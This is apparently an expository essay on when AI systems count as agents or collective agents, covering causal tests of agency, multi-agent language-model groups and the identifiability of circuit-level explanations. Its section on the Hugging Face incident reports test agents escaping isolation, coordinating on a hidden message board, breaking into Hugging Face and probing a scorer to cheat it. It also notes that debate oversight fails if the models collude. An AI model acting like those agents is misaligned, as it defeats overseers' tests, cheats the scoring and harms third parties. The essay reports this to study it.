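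If someone moves the cheese once, after the mouse has settled on a policy, the mouse will go the wrong way whether or not it wants cheese. The experimenters have to change where the cheese usually is and let the mouse learn about the change. Kenton and colleagues call the rule that determines a variable its mechanism, and they look for cases where changing one mechanism changes another. They prove that, under suitable assumptions, an algorithm can use the results of enough such experiments to identify which variables are decisions and which are the objectives those decisions serve.

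This has two advantages over the test by Orseau and colleagues, which checks whether a goal gives a shorter description of behaviour than a mechanical rule does. First, the description of a single choice between left and right is so short that no goal can compress it. Second, a test based only on what a system actually does might wrongly classify the rock as an agent.

The definition has the awkward consequence that most networks trained by reinforcement learning aren't agents by themselves. A thermostat isn't one either, because if someone rewired the heater to cool the room, the thermostat would still switch it on in the cold. The thermostat and its designers together are an agent, because the designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring. Likewise, a trained network's weights are fixed, so the finished policy can't adapt. Kenton and colleagues conclude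 that the agent is the training process, which would have produced a different policy in a different environment. They consider this an insight, because simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them.

A language model is a less clear case. If its instructions mention that two buttons have swapped functions, it can change its behavior without any change to its weights. Kenton and colleagues count humans as agents partly because we respond to such information, so a language model could pass their test, which a maze-solving network would fail.

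### One agent in place of several

We often predict what a company will do without thinking about its employees. Jørgensen and colleagues ask when this is legitimate, and their answer uses causal abstraction. A detailed causal model describes every member of the group, and a simpler one describes the group as a whole. To connect the two, one needs a translation of outcomes and a translation of interventions, meaning changes an experimenter could make. The simple model is a causal abstraction of the detailed one if both routes lead to the same place:

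P(translated outcome | intervention on the detailed model) = P(outcome in the simple model | translated intervention)

This has to hold for every intervention that the translation covers, including no intervention. The group is a collective agent if the simple model contains one agent that always responds rationally to some utility function. Like Dennett, Jørgensen and colleagues ask only whether the attribution predicts behaviour, and they leave open what goes on inside. To avoid the triviality problem, they require a "non-trivial" agent's policy to change in at least some circumstances. Otherwise a rock would qualify, since anything it does is optimal under a utility function that values all outcomes equally.

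The main example is the actor and critic that many reinforcement learning systems use, including the game-playing agents of Langosco and colleagues. The critic predicts how much reward each action will bring and is scored only on its accuracy. The actor picks the action with the highest predicted reward. Neither part is maximising reward, because the critic would score just as well by correctly predicting no reward, and the actor would score just as well if the critic's high predictions were wrong.

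Some made-up numbers show how the pair still ends up pursuing reward. The actor has two buttons. The left one turns on a lamp with probability 0.2, and the right one does so with probability 0.8. A reward follows with probability 0.9 if the lamp is on and 0.1 if it is off. The critic's most accurate predictions are the true averages:

- left: 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26
- right: 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74

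The actor therefore presses the right button. If an experimenter now changes the probability of reward to 0.1 when the lamp is on and 0.9 when it is off, the critic's predictions swap and the actor presses the left button. A simpler model, with one agent that picks whichever button brings more reward, predicts the same choices as the actor-critic model. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that the two models agree for all possible probabilities, at least in a problem with a single decision. Treating the pair as one agent with its own incentive also solves a puzzle that Kenton and colleagues had raised. A standard method for reading incentives off a causal diagram implies that neither the actor nor the critic has any reason to influence the lamp, yet the system as a whole obviously influences it.

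The simple model has no critic, so it can't predict what happens if someone tampers with the critic. If the experimenter fixes the critic's predictions at 0.26 and 0.74 and then reverses the rewards, the actor will keep pressing the right button and will usually get nothing. The pair therefore pursues reward only as long as the critic keeps learning. In a typical system of this kind, the critic helps only during training, so the result applies to the training process and not the finished network.

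Two agents with the same goal are not always a collective agent, because how they reason about each other also matters. Jørgensen and colleagues describe two players who each choose 0 or 1 and share whatever they earn. They get 2 points if both choose 1, 1 point if both choose 0, and nothing if they differ. A single agent making both choices would always pick 1 and 1. But if both players have settled on 0, neither can gain by switching alone, so the pair may stay there, which the one-agent model doesn't predict. The pair does become a collective agent if each player chooses assuming that the other will adapt.

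Jørgensen and colleagues also prove that if no member of a group would change its policy whatever happened elsewhere, the group can't be a non-trivial agent either. A row of thermostats is one example, however long the row. The proof assumes that every change in the simple model corresponds to some change among the members, and that the simple model keeps all the information the group's decision depends on. Without the second assumption, a group can seem to adapt when it doesn't. For example, machines with fixed rules might close a road for snow and leave it open for rain, while the simple model records only "bad weather". When winter comes, the group's response to bad weather changes, although no machine has changed its rule.

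Jørgensen and colleagues hope that results like this will be useful for safety schemes in which AI systems check one another. In one such scheme, two models argue opposite sides of a question in front of a judge. The scheme fails if the two models are in effect a single agent with some other aim. However, the theorem applies only to members with fixed policies, so it doesn't cover language models that can adapt to each other.

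### Countries as agents

Few groups fit a one-agent model exactly, so Jørgensen and colleagues also tried to measure how closely a group fits. They simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total. Each country votes on how much to pollute, and each citizen has a utility function of the form

U = a·q − b·q² − d·Q²

where q is the country's pollution and Q is the world's. Citizens gain from their own country's pollution, though less and less as it grows, and lose from the total. The interventions reduce some citizens' a, as a tax or a campaign might. In the simple model, each country is one agent with a utility function of the same form, and a neural network learns to translate changes in the citizens' preferences into a change in the country's.

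They compared three ways of voting. Under the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism, payments give citizens a reason to report their preferences honestly, and the country picks the level with the highest total utility. Under median voting, the country picks the middle preference. Under random dictatorship, a randomly chosen citizen decides. The table shows the average error in predicting pollution, summed over the five countries, on 500 new interventions. The baseline always predicts the pollution level from before the intervention.

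| Voting rule | Error of the baseline | Error of the one-agent-per-country model | Compared with the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves | 1.254 | 0.062 | 95.0% lower |
| Median | 1.248 | 0.142 | 88.6% lower |
| Random dictator | 4.645 | 5.077 | 9.3% higher |

The good result in the first row was guaranteed. Adding utility functions of this form gives another of the same form, so under that mechanism each country is exactly the agent the simple model describes, and the experiment only checks that the method can find it. Under random dictatorship, a single rational person makes each decision, but it is a different person each time, so no fixed goal predicts the country's choices.

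The result for median voting is less of a discovery than it seems. In the simple model, a country's rational choice is q = α/2 − δQ, where α measures how much it gains from polluting and δ how much it minds the world total. For any set of pollution levels, there are values of α that would make those levels rational. The neural network sets each country's α and may use the preferences of all 1,000 citizens, including foreigners. With that much freedom, it could fit almost any voting rule that isn't random. A stricter test would let each country's goal depend only on its own citizens. Jørgensen and colleagues present the simulation as a proof of concept and say that the right restrictions on the translation depend on the case.

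The example does show that the same members can act more or less like a single agent depending on the rules they work under. Economists have long studied this in firms. If a gold miner earns a fixed wage and his employer can't see how hard he works, he has no reason to dig hard, so the two of them don't act like one agent that wants gold. A bonus for finding gold brings them closer to that. Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, argue that the same problem arises in systems where one language model assigns tasks to others. The supervising model doesn't see everything the others have read or reasoned about, and their goals may differ from its own. Having one model in charge therefore doesn't prove that the system has one goal.

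### More than the sum of the members

Another approach is to look for a sign that the members form a whole, without first proposing a goal. That sign is synergy, which is information that several things provide together but not separately.

Suppose two independent bits are each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and we want to know whether they differ. If we know either bit alone, the answer is still a coin toss, but if we know both, we know the answer. Information theorists measure how much we learn in bits of information, where one bit is enough to settle a question with two equally likely answers.

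| What we want to know | From the first bit | From the second bit | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether two independent bits differ | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| The value of the first bit, when the second is a copy of it | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The whole bit of information in the top row is synergy, while in the bottom row it is redundancy, because either bit alone provides it. In general, the information two sources provide together is the sum of what only the first provides, what only the second provides, what is found in both (redundancy), and what they provide only in combination (synergy).

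In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) looked for synergy in groups of language models playing a guessing game. Each member names a whole number, and the numbers have to add up to a hidden target. The members can't communicate, don't see each other's guesses, and don't know the size of the group. After each round they learn only whether the total was too high or too low.

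The game is hard for a group of identical players. Suppose the target is 100 and ten players each guess 8. The total of 80 is too low, so they all go up to 12, and now 120 is too high. They can go back and forth like this for a long time. They do better if some react strongly and others keep their guesses the same, but nobody assigns the roles.

Riedl ran 600 groups of ten copies of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and randomly assigned 200 groups to each of three conditions. In the first, the models received only the rules. In the second, each model also received a persona with a name, an occupation and a personality. In the third, the models received personas and an instruction to think about what the other players might do. Some models used their personas in their reasoning, including one that explained its opening guess by citing its persona's experience of corralling cattle.

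One of Riedl's tests compares how well the group's current error predicts its next error with how well the members' guesses do so separately:

score = information from the group's error − the sum of the information from each member's guess

A positive score means the whole predicts its own future better than the parts do. The test can miss synergy because it counts redundant information once for every member who has it. If two members and the group's error all provide the same bit of information, the score is 1 − 2 = −1. Another test measures the synergy between pairs of members directly. To see what scores would arise by chance, Riedl shuffled the guesses among members or shifted the members' guesses in time relative to each other.

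Only about 3.5% of the groups passed the first test individually at the usual threshold, fewer than the 5% expected by chance. The evidence for synergy comes from pooling the groups. After correction for bias, the typical score was above zero in all three conditions, most clearly in the first (p ≈ 10⁻¹⁶) and least clearly in the third (p = 0.02). The test on pairs also found synergy in every condition, so synergy was present even in groups that Riedl describes as uncoordinated.

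More groups had members who consistently behaved differently from one another when the members had personas, and still more did with the added instruction. The guesses of three members together carried information about the group's next error only in the third condition. But they carried hardly more than the guesses of the most informative two, which suggests that the members were mostly aligning with the same feedback and not combining in complicated ways.

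Riedl concludes that the instruction turned the models from a collection of individuals into an integrated, goal-directed unit. That is a strong conclusion to draw from these tests, since the groups in the three conditions didn't differ significantly in how often they hit the target. Neither synergy nor redundancy alone predicted success, but groups with plenty of both did better. This fits research on human teams, where members need a common aim as well as different contributions. The instruction's estimated effect on results through increased synergy just missed significance (p = 0.053). Three other large models gave similar results, but the small Llama 8B mostly failed to break out of the back and forth.

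Riedl also warns that synergy doesn't imply sophisticated thinking, because it turns up in systems as simple as the spread of a disease. It doesn't imply a goal either. Ten players who swing back and forth around the target may have synergy without getting any closer, and an actor and a critic can pursue reward together with or without synergy. One could test whether the group as a whole was pursuing the target by secretly swapping the meanings of "too high" and "too low" and seeing whether the group recovered. Kenton and colleagues have this kind of change in mind.

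Agents don't form a group just because many of them can reach each other. *Topological Collapse of Higher-Order Interactions Bottlenecks Collective Intelligence in AI Agent Societies* (Lu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) examines Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents with 1.6 million registered members, of whom about 174,000 had been active. No one replied to 93.5% of the posts. The discussions that did occur usually consisted of one popular agent's post and many commenters who ignored each other.

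Lu and colleagues blame the pattern of interaction rather than the agents' abilities, but their experiments with 22 language models suggest that the models matter too. Under identical conditions, the share of agents that adopted a new norm ranged from almost none to almost all, depending on the model. The platform is also a messy test case, because two thirds of its active agents showed at least one sign of being puppet accounts, and about a third of the profiled agents had an identifiable human operator.

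### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, a much more cohesive group formed by accident. OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents on cybersecurity problems, each supposedly isolated from the rest. Mistakes in the test made some problems impossible, and the agents given those problems looked for ways to cheat, discovered each other, and set up a message board. Over the following days, some of them broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

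OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate, two from the nonprofit METR and one from Redwood Research. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that roughly 1,200 agents used the board between 8 and 13 July and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in the attack. Its main purpose seems to have been to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that the agents could trick it into passing them.

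Wijk and colleagues write that the agents with impossible problems had "a common objective". This could mean that each agent wanted to pass its own test, so they had the same kind of goal and cooperated because it helped each of them. It could also mean that they wanted the group to succeed, whatever happened to them individually. A trick that works for everyone serves both aims, so we can't tell from most of the cooperation which one the agents had.

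The best evidence for the second reading is that some agents risked their own success. Learning how the scorer worked sometimes required an agent to break its own task or end its run early. Agents volunteered for this, and several crashed or ended their own runs while sending back information that could help only the others. Agents also warned newcomers not to look at a cheat that they thought would disqualify anyone who had seen it. An agent whose only goal was to pass its own test would have no reason to do either.

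These sacrifices may have been smaller than they sound. Some agents acted as recruiters and looked for others with little budget left. One recruiter argued that the agent it was messaging had already seen the cheat and so had nothing to lose, while the experiment could save hundreds. (OpenAI hadn't actually set up the check the agents were worried about.) An agent with nothing to lose gives up little by helping, but since it also has nothing to gain, its help still suggests at least a weak preference for the others' success.

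A single agent controlling all 1,200 members would have used those with the least to lose for the riskiest experiments, and that is roughly what happened. But it wouldn't have had to persuade anyone, whereas the recruiters sometimes applied considerable pressure. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) describes one agent that wrote "We should obey collective" in its reasoning, then tried to delay, and finally seems to have agreed to an experiment that would make it fail. The delay suggests that it still had a conflicting aim of its own.

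The group also changed direction quickly. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% soon joined in, though some perhaps only briefly. Hundreds dropped other projects to join. A collective agent would respond to a new opportunity like this, but so would hundreds of separate agents that read the same message and each thought the plan was promising. This is especially likely if most of them were copies of one model, because agents with the same weights tend to reach the same conclusions even without a group goal. According to Greenblatt's (2026) summary, also titled *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, most of the activity came from an internal OpenAI model, and about 5% came from GPT-5.6 Sol.

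The board had some of the organisation that List and Pettit look for. It held a shared record of the agents' findings, and the agents developed signals such as HOLD and VETO to avoid interfering with each other's work. One agent handed out about a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had at some point received work that originated with it. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached several milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone. But the coordination sometimes broke down into conflict, and it is unclear how much of it helped. The agents didn't find a general way to fool the scorer during the period studied.

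Observers outside the investigation read the evidence differently. Mother Jones quotes Andrew Hall, a researcher at Anthropic, who was struck by the agents' focus on collective efforts over individual goals. David Rein of METR called them "a complex mini-society". A society can have customs, leaders and self-sacrificing members without pursuing one goal as a group, so the two descriptions aren't equivalent.

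The agents' written reasoning suggests a mixture of motives. They recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical. Wijk and colleagues report that the agents joined because they thought the board's research would be broadly useful and because they were generally inclined to help their "peers". According to Greenblatt, the most common reason was to learn how the scorer worked, but some agents were looking for solutions to their own problems. If these were separate agents that each wanted to pass and also cared somewhat about helping each other, that would explain both why some volunteered and why recruiters were needed. On this reading, "the group wanted to beat the scorer" is a summary that predicts a good deal but leaves out the bargaining between agents.

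The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, far too much text to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them, although copies of that model had taken part in the events. They found its analysis unreliable in places and weren't confident that they would have noticed if it had lied. They also couldn't run the main internal model, and OpenAI said that its own researchers couldn't either. The investigators therefore couldn't repeat the events with one thing changed. For instance, they couldn't give some agents on the board a problem that those agents could solve honestly and see whether they still worked for the others.

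## Why can several explanations fit the same network?

Unlike the investigators of the Hugging Face attack, someone studying a small network on a laptop can rerun it as often as they like and change any number inside it. Even then, several explanations of the network may pass every test.

In statistics, a model is identifiable if enough data would single out one set of values for its parameters. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to explanations of networks. An explanation is identifiable if it is the only one that meets a fixed set of standards.

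Suppose a light with two switches is on when exactly one switch is on, a rule called exclusive or (XOR). One program for this rule checks whether at least one switch is on and whether both are, and turns on the light if at least one is but not both. Another checks whether only the left switch is on and whether only the right one is, and turns on the light in either case. Both programs give the same result for all four settings of the switches, so we can't tell from a network's behaviour which one it has learned.

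Only the first program needs to detect that both switches are on, but looking inside the network doesn't settle whether it does this. A neuron's activation is a number, and someone has to choose which numbers count as a detection, because nothing in the network determines that. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0 when neither switch is on, 0.5 when one is and 1 when both are. With a threshold of 0.25, the neuron detects that at least one switch is on, and with a threshold of 0.75, it detects that both are.

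### Counting the explanations

Méloux and colleagues trained networks so small that they could list the possible explanations and test them all. Their main example computes XOR with two hidden layers of three neurons each. They searched it in both of the ways that researchers use on larger networks:

- Starting from the network, they listed every circuit, ran each one with the rest of the network removed, and kept those that still computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to read each neuron in the circuit as a logic gate, such as "both" or "neither", so that the gates and the activations agreed throughout.
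- Starting from an algorithm, they looked for groups of neurons that could hold its intermediate results. They tested each placement with interchange interventions, and counted it as perfect if every swap changed the network's output exactly as it would change the algorithm's.

The first search found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 readings each, or about 45,500 explanations. The second search tested only two algorithms and found 159 perfect placements, including at least one for each. Méloux and colleagues consider most of these explanations incompatible because they propose different algorithms or put the same algorithm in different places.

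Some of this ambiguity arises only because each neuron is described too coarsely. In another of the paper's networks, one neuron's activation is above 0.321 only when both inputs are off, and above −0.003 unless both are on. It can therefore stand for "neither" or "not both", depending on the cutoff. Its activation roughly tracks how many inputs are on, so an explanation that allowed it three values instead of two would cover both readings. The circuits must also overlap a great deal, since there are only six hidden neurons to choose from. But describing each neuron in more detail wouldn't tell us which circuit to prefer.

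The number of explanations rises steeply with the size of the network. With two neurons in each hidden layer, the median was 38 explanations from the first search and 8 from the second. With five neurons in each layer, the medians were 910,000 and 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect placement of an algorithm, and none had exactly one reading of a circuit. The circuit counts are too low, because the researchers had to skip the densest circuits.

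Méloux and colleagues doubt that simplicity can settle which explanation is right, since it seems arbitrary to reject a completely different explanation because it uses one more neuron. More promisingly, networks that had to learn several logic gates at once had fewer explanations, although the number stopped clearly falling after four gates. A network with more to learn has less spare capacity. Large language models have a lot to learn but also a lot of capacity, so it is unclear whether they would have fewer explanations too.

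The researchers couldn't list every explanation of a larger network, so they searched only part of the network. They trained it, with two layers of 128 neurons and several smaller layers, to tell a handwritten 0 from a handwritten 1. The last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. If the earlier layers contain at least one valid circuit, the whole network has at least 3,209.

### How much the map can do

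To explain a network with an algorithm, we also need a map that translates the network's activations into the algorithm's terms. The line at 0.25 or 0.75 is a very simple map. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) asked what happens when the map can be as complicated as we like.

They used causal abstraction, which Jørgensen and colleagues also use to compare a group with a single agent. They transformed a layer's activations with a reversible function, swapped part of the result for the corresponding part from another input, reversed the transformation and let the network continue. The match is perfect if the network's answer always agrees with the algorithm's after the same swap.

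Sutter and colleagues prove that some map gives a perfect match between any algorithm and any network under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs form a list, however long, as texts do.
- The activations in every layer still identify the input exactly.
- In every layer, some activations would produce each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to hold the algorithm's steps in order.
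- The network does the task correctly, as the algorithm does.

If the activations identify the input, the map can compute the value of every variable in the algorithm for that input. If each output can be produced by some activations, the map can also turn the swapped values back into activations that produce the algorithm's answer. The map then computes the algorithm itself, and the network only has to carry the information.

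The proof shows that such a map exists but not that anyone could find it. Sutter and colleagues found good ones by training reversible neural networks to serve as maps. One experiment used Pythia, a family of openly available language models, and sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should end with "Juana". The algorithm they tested first works out the order in which the names appear and then uses that order to choose a name. The non-linear maps matched this algorithm perfectly to models with random weights, which had learned nothing, and less closely to small trained models that can't do the task.

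So a perfect score after interventions can be worthless. Sutter and colleagues exposed these maps by testing one on names that weren't in its training examples. It mostly failed, which suggests that it had memorised what to do with particular names.

Another remedy is to allow only linear maps. A rotation of the space of activations can't compute an algorithm, so a good match has to depend more on the network itself. In the largest Pythia model that Sutter and colleagues studied (410 million parameters), rotations matched the algorithm well only as the model learned the task, while a complicated non-linear map matched it almost perfectly throughout training.

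People usually defend the restriction to linear maps with the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks store pieces of information along directions in activation space. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps to anyone with reason to believe the hypothesis holds for the features they are looking for. They lean towards it in the Pythia experiment too, but admit that they can't formally justify the intuition. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) adds that nobody knows of a pretrained large language model that stores a causal variable non-linearly. But small recurrent networks that repeat sequences of symbols do store information non-linearly, so linear maps could miss information that a network does store.

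Linear maps can also mislead researchers. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that some link unrelated features in a way that imitates the variable a researcher is looking for. In one test, the gender of a sentence's subject appeared to control whether its verb was singular or plural. Maps limited to rotations avoid some of these errors but fail on tasks that need more flexibility. Saha and colleagues faced the same trade-off when they looked for modules at three levels of strictness.

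### One agent or five

Suppose one researcher thinks the maze-solving network is a single agent with two goals, and another thinks it contains five subagents that vote on each move. Each can write an algorithm that makes the same moves as the network. If the theorem's assumptions hold, each algorithm has a map that matches it perfectly to the same activations. The second researcher could then point to where the network holds each subagent's vote, replace one vote with a vote from another maze, and see the mouse turn as predicted. The first researcher could do an equally impressive experiment that treats the network as one agent.

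Language models allow even more explanations, because the factoring theorem of Lee, Kondor and Ngo lets us split almost any set of output probabilities into as many subagents as we want. An algorithm could compute the probabilities of five such subagents, pool them and output the most likely token. If we allow a flexible enough map between the algorithm and the network's activations, we could find all five subagents in the activations, including the one that favours tea.

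Jørgensen and colleagues' translation for groups has some of this freedom. They require each variable in the simple model to correspond to its own set of variables in the detailed one, without overlap, but their basic definition hardly limits how the values translate. With a group of people or programs, we at least know who the members are and what each one does, whereas inside a network we also need the translation to identify the members.

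The experiments of Sutter and colleagues suggest that a researcher testing a claim about subagents should fit the map on some mazes, try it on others that differ in relevant ways, and run the same search on an untrained network. If the five votes also appear in the untrained network, they come from the map. The same concern applies to the picture of the grid that Arghal and colleagues decoded from a language model. A neural network probe decoded it far better than a linear one, so the probe may have computed part of the picture itself.

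When several explanations still fit a network equally well, how much that matters depends on what the explanation is for. Méloux and colleagues mention that the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics describe the world in different terms but predict the same results. Someone who wants to predict or control a network can likewise use whichever explanation works, and Dennett could accept having more than one. The choice matters more to a representationalist, because if a goal is a state inside the network, two explanations that put it in different places can't both be right about where it is.

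### Rival circuits in language models

The small networks that Méloux and colleagues studied are very different from language models. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for the same problem in GPT-2, using sentences like the one about Juana and Kristi. Their method finds one circuit and then searches again with a penalty for reusing its connections. It produced two circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections. Each chose the right name every time when all connections outside it were switched off. They shared only 96 connections, about 4% of those that appeared in either.

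In 20 searches of this kind, 7,382 connections appeared in at least one circuit and only 11 appeared in all 20. Without the penalty, 20 ordinary searches still had only 20 of 6,560 connections in common. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the way a language model adds up contributions from many components, which means different selections can have nearly the same total. A small difference in the total doesn't matter as long as the right name still scores highest.

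But the test is lenient, because a circuit passes if it scores the right name above the other name in the sentence, whatever it does with all other words. Chen and colleagues also tried another method of discovering circuits, using two standards. When circuits only had to score the right name higher, the least similar pair shared 6% of their connections. When they had to reproduce the model's probabilities for every possible next word, the least similar pair shared 34%. As with the networks that learned several logic gates, fewer explanations seem to fit when they have to account for more behavior.

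The 11 connections common to all 20 circuits choose the right name more than 90% of the time on their own. Chen and colleagues cut them down to three, which still managed 86.7%. They argue that none of the three is essential on its own, since the full model is right at least 99.8% of the time when any one is removed. They also found good circuits without any of the three when they treated sentences with different name orders as separate tasks. But removing any two of the three from the full model reduced its accuracy to about 31%, which is worse than guessing, and the search found no good circuit for the combined task without them. These results look more like a shared core with some backup than many independent mechanisms.

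### Many circuits, perhaps one mechanism

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) argue that circuits with different connections can carry out the same computation. They studied five Pythia models with between 70 million and 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to copy from a sequence, so after A B C D and later A B C, they should produce D. The researchers sorted tokens into four bands by their frequency in the training text and added a mixed set for comparison. They searched for circuits three times in each of these five conditions for each model, which gave 75 circuits.

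Circuits from different frequency bands had different connections, and those for rare tokens were larger, but these differences were weak evidence that the models handle rare and common tokens by different mechanisms. The connections found in only one band also helped with the others. In every model except the smallest, the connections common to most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. In interchange interventions, activations from one band could replace those from another. Repeated searches within a single band also produced different circuits, so much of the variation came from the search.

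A test that finds no difference is convincing only if it could have detected one. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore trained small networks to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another. Ablation confirmed that six of these networks used different components for the two rules, and the researchers' tests detected the difference. A smaller study of subject-verb agreement gave much the same result as the copying task. The team didn't look for specialisation at particular positions in the text or among features inside a component.

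They also found that a common way of testing circuits hides the problem. Many researchers keep every outgoing connection of each component in a circuit, including connections that the search rejected. This can make a circuit look up to 85 percentage points more accurate than it is with only its own connections.

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) formalizes the idea that circuits describe a mechanism in too much detail. It defines an interpretation as a simpler causal model that abstracts from a circuit, so different circuits can have the same interpretation. Interpretations are the right level of detail for deciding whether there is one agent or many. Two circuits that both steer a mouse towards cheese aren't two subagents just because they use different connections.

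This doesn't remove the ambiguity, however. In the small XOR networks, both different circuits and different algorithms fitted the same network. Simplifying a circuit into a model also requires a map between the two, and a map with too few constraints can make any two circuits look the same. Bayat Makou and colleagues' conclusion is better supported because they moved connections and activations from one condition to another and checked that they still worked.

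### When a few neurons are enough

Researchers often support an explanation by changing a small group of neurons and showing that the model's answer changes. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) tested how much of such a group is necessary. One question was who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. The answer is Scar, but Yavuz made a model stop halfway and answer "Simba", the main character. He did this by copying in the activations of 12 neurons from a run in which the model had to name that character.

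He used three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters and asked each up to 11 questions of this kind. Twelve neurons have 4,096 subsets, and he tested them all. The full group made the model prefer the halfway answer in 28 of 32 cases, while random neurons never did. For the question about *The Lion King*, four neurons were enough in one model, seven in another and eight in the third.

In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the answer. This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the model only slightly favored the right answer, but in 4 of the 13 where it favored it more strongly. That makes sense, because many different small changes can tip a close decision. Yavuz chose the dividing line after looking at some of the results and considered only the 12 neurons he had selected, so this finding needs a larger test. If it holds, researchers who look for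 a cheese-seeking part of the maze network should avoid relying on mazes where the mouse's decision was close.

Earlier in the study, Yavuz found 12 neurons in a smaller model that seemed to matter for questions about capital cities. Ablating them, by setting their activations to zero, reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while ablating random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the 12 neurons' activations with those from questions about other capitals changed almost nothing. The neurons had nearly the same activations for every question, so although the model depended on them, they didn't store anything about a particular city. Similarly, someone who disabled a group of neurons and saw a network stop pursuing its goal could wrongly conclude that the neurons represented the goal.

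### Stable circuits

If small changes in the examples produce different circuits, it is hard to trust any of them. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) offers a guarantee against this. The procedure deletes examples at random from the set that defines a task, runs an existing discovery method on the rest, and repeats this many times. It includes a component in the circuit if nearly all the runs include it, excludes it if nearly all exclude it, and otherwise makes no decision about it.

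They prove that, with high statistical confidence, the decisions it does make would survive any r changes to the examples, where a change adds, removes or replaces one:

r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down

Here p is the probability of deleting each example and τ is the share of runs that must agree. If p is 0.9 and τ is 0.95, the formula gives about 5.7, so the decisions would stay the same after any five changes.

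Anani and colleagues tested this on image-recognition networks and GPT-2. The certified circuits had up to 80% fewer components than ordinary ones and were often more accurate, especially on unfamiliar kinds of images. A circuit for recognising African crocodiles, for example, kept neurons that respond to teeth and left out one that responds to birds. Neurons like the bird one probably reflect chance features of the original photographs.

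However, a stable circuit may not be the only one. The guarantee covers changes to the examples but not to the discovery method, so another method could produce a different circuit that is just as stable. Chen and colleagues got different circuits from the same method by penalising connections they had already found. A circuit for seeking cheese could therefore stay the same when any five mazes are replaced, even if other circuits work equally well.

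## How many experiments would settle the question?

To be sure that no other circuit for seeking cheese works as well as the one they found, researchers would have to test all the others. They can do this in a tiny network with 14 components. Each component is either in a circuit or out of it, so there are 2^14, or 16,384, subsets. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which give about 2 × 10^43 subsets. A computer that tested a billion of them every second would need about 7 × 10^26 years. Dividing the model more finely, into its 124 million weights, gives a number of subsets that is about 37 million digits long.

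Someone who wants to know whether a network is one agent or several has to divide it into groups, and this gives even more possibilities. There are five ways to divide three components: all together, all separate, or any one of them apart from the other two. The number then grows much faster than the number of subsets:

| Components | Subsets | Ways to divide them into groups |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 115,975 |
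| 14 | 16,384 | about 191 million |
| 20 | about 1 million | about 5 × 10^13 |

These figures assume that each component belongs to exactly one group. If groups can overlap, there are more.

But a question with many possible answers can still be easy. Ten names can go in more than 3.6 million orders, yet a few dozen comparisons are enough to alphabetize them. The difficulty of finding circuits depends on whether a similar shortcut exists.

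### Which searches have shortcuts

*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) studies this for multi-layer perceptrons, simple networks that also form part of every transformer. It calls a question intractable if no method can answer it for every network in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the network's size. Its intractability results, like most, rest on a conjecture that nearly all computer scientists accept. The table covers questions about a network's answer to a known input.

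| Question | Is there a fast method for every network? |
|---|---|
| Can some set of at most k neurons produce the network's answer alone? | No |
| Is there a set of at most k neurons whose removal changes the answer? | No |
| Is there a set of at most k neurons that carries over another input's answer when someone copies in its activations? | No |
| Do some k neurons include at least one from every circuit that works alone? | No |
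| How many circuits work alone? | No |
| Which circuit works alone and has at least one neuron it can't do without? | Yes |
| Which neurons respond strongly to one set of inputs and weakly to another? | Yes |
| Does the answer survive the removal of any k neurons from a given group? | Only if the group is small |

Accepting an approximate answer doesn't help much. For instance, no fast method can guarantee finding a circuit with at most a fixed number of neurons more than the smallest one. Finding a circuit that works alone is also hard in networks with few layers, and even when the circuit is small. Researchers can check all pairs of neurons, or perhaps all triples, but each neuron added to the group multiplies the work by roughly the size of the network. Finding a small circuit that works on every possible input is harder still. Adolfi and colleagues think this partly explains why circuits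 that pass researchers' tests often fail on unfamiliar inputs.

There is a shortcut for finding a circuit with one indispensable neuron. Suppose we remove a network's neurons one at a time, in any order. The full network gives the right answer and an empty one doesn't, so some removal must make the answer wrong. The neurons present just before that removal form a working circuit, and the removed neuron is indispensable to it. The circuit may also include many neurons that do nothing. A well-known method of automated circuit discovery works much like this. According to Adolfi and colleagues, that is why it can find useful circuits but often includes unnecessary parts, and why its results vary so much.

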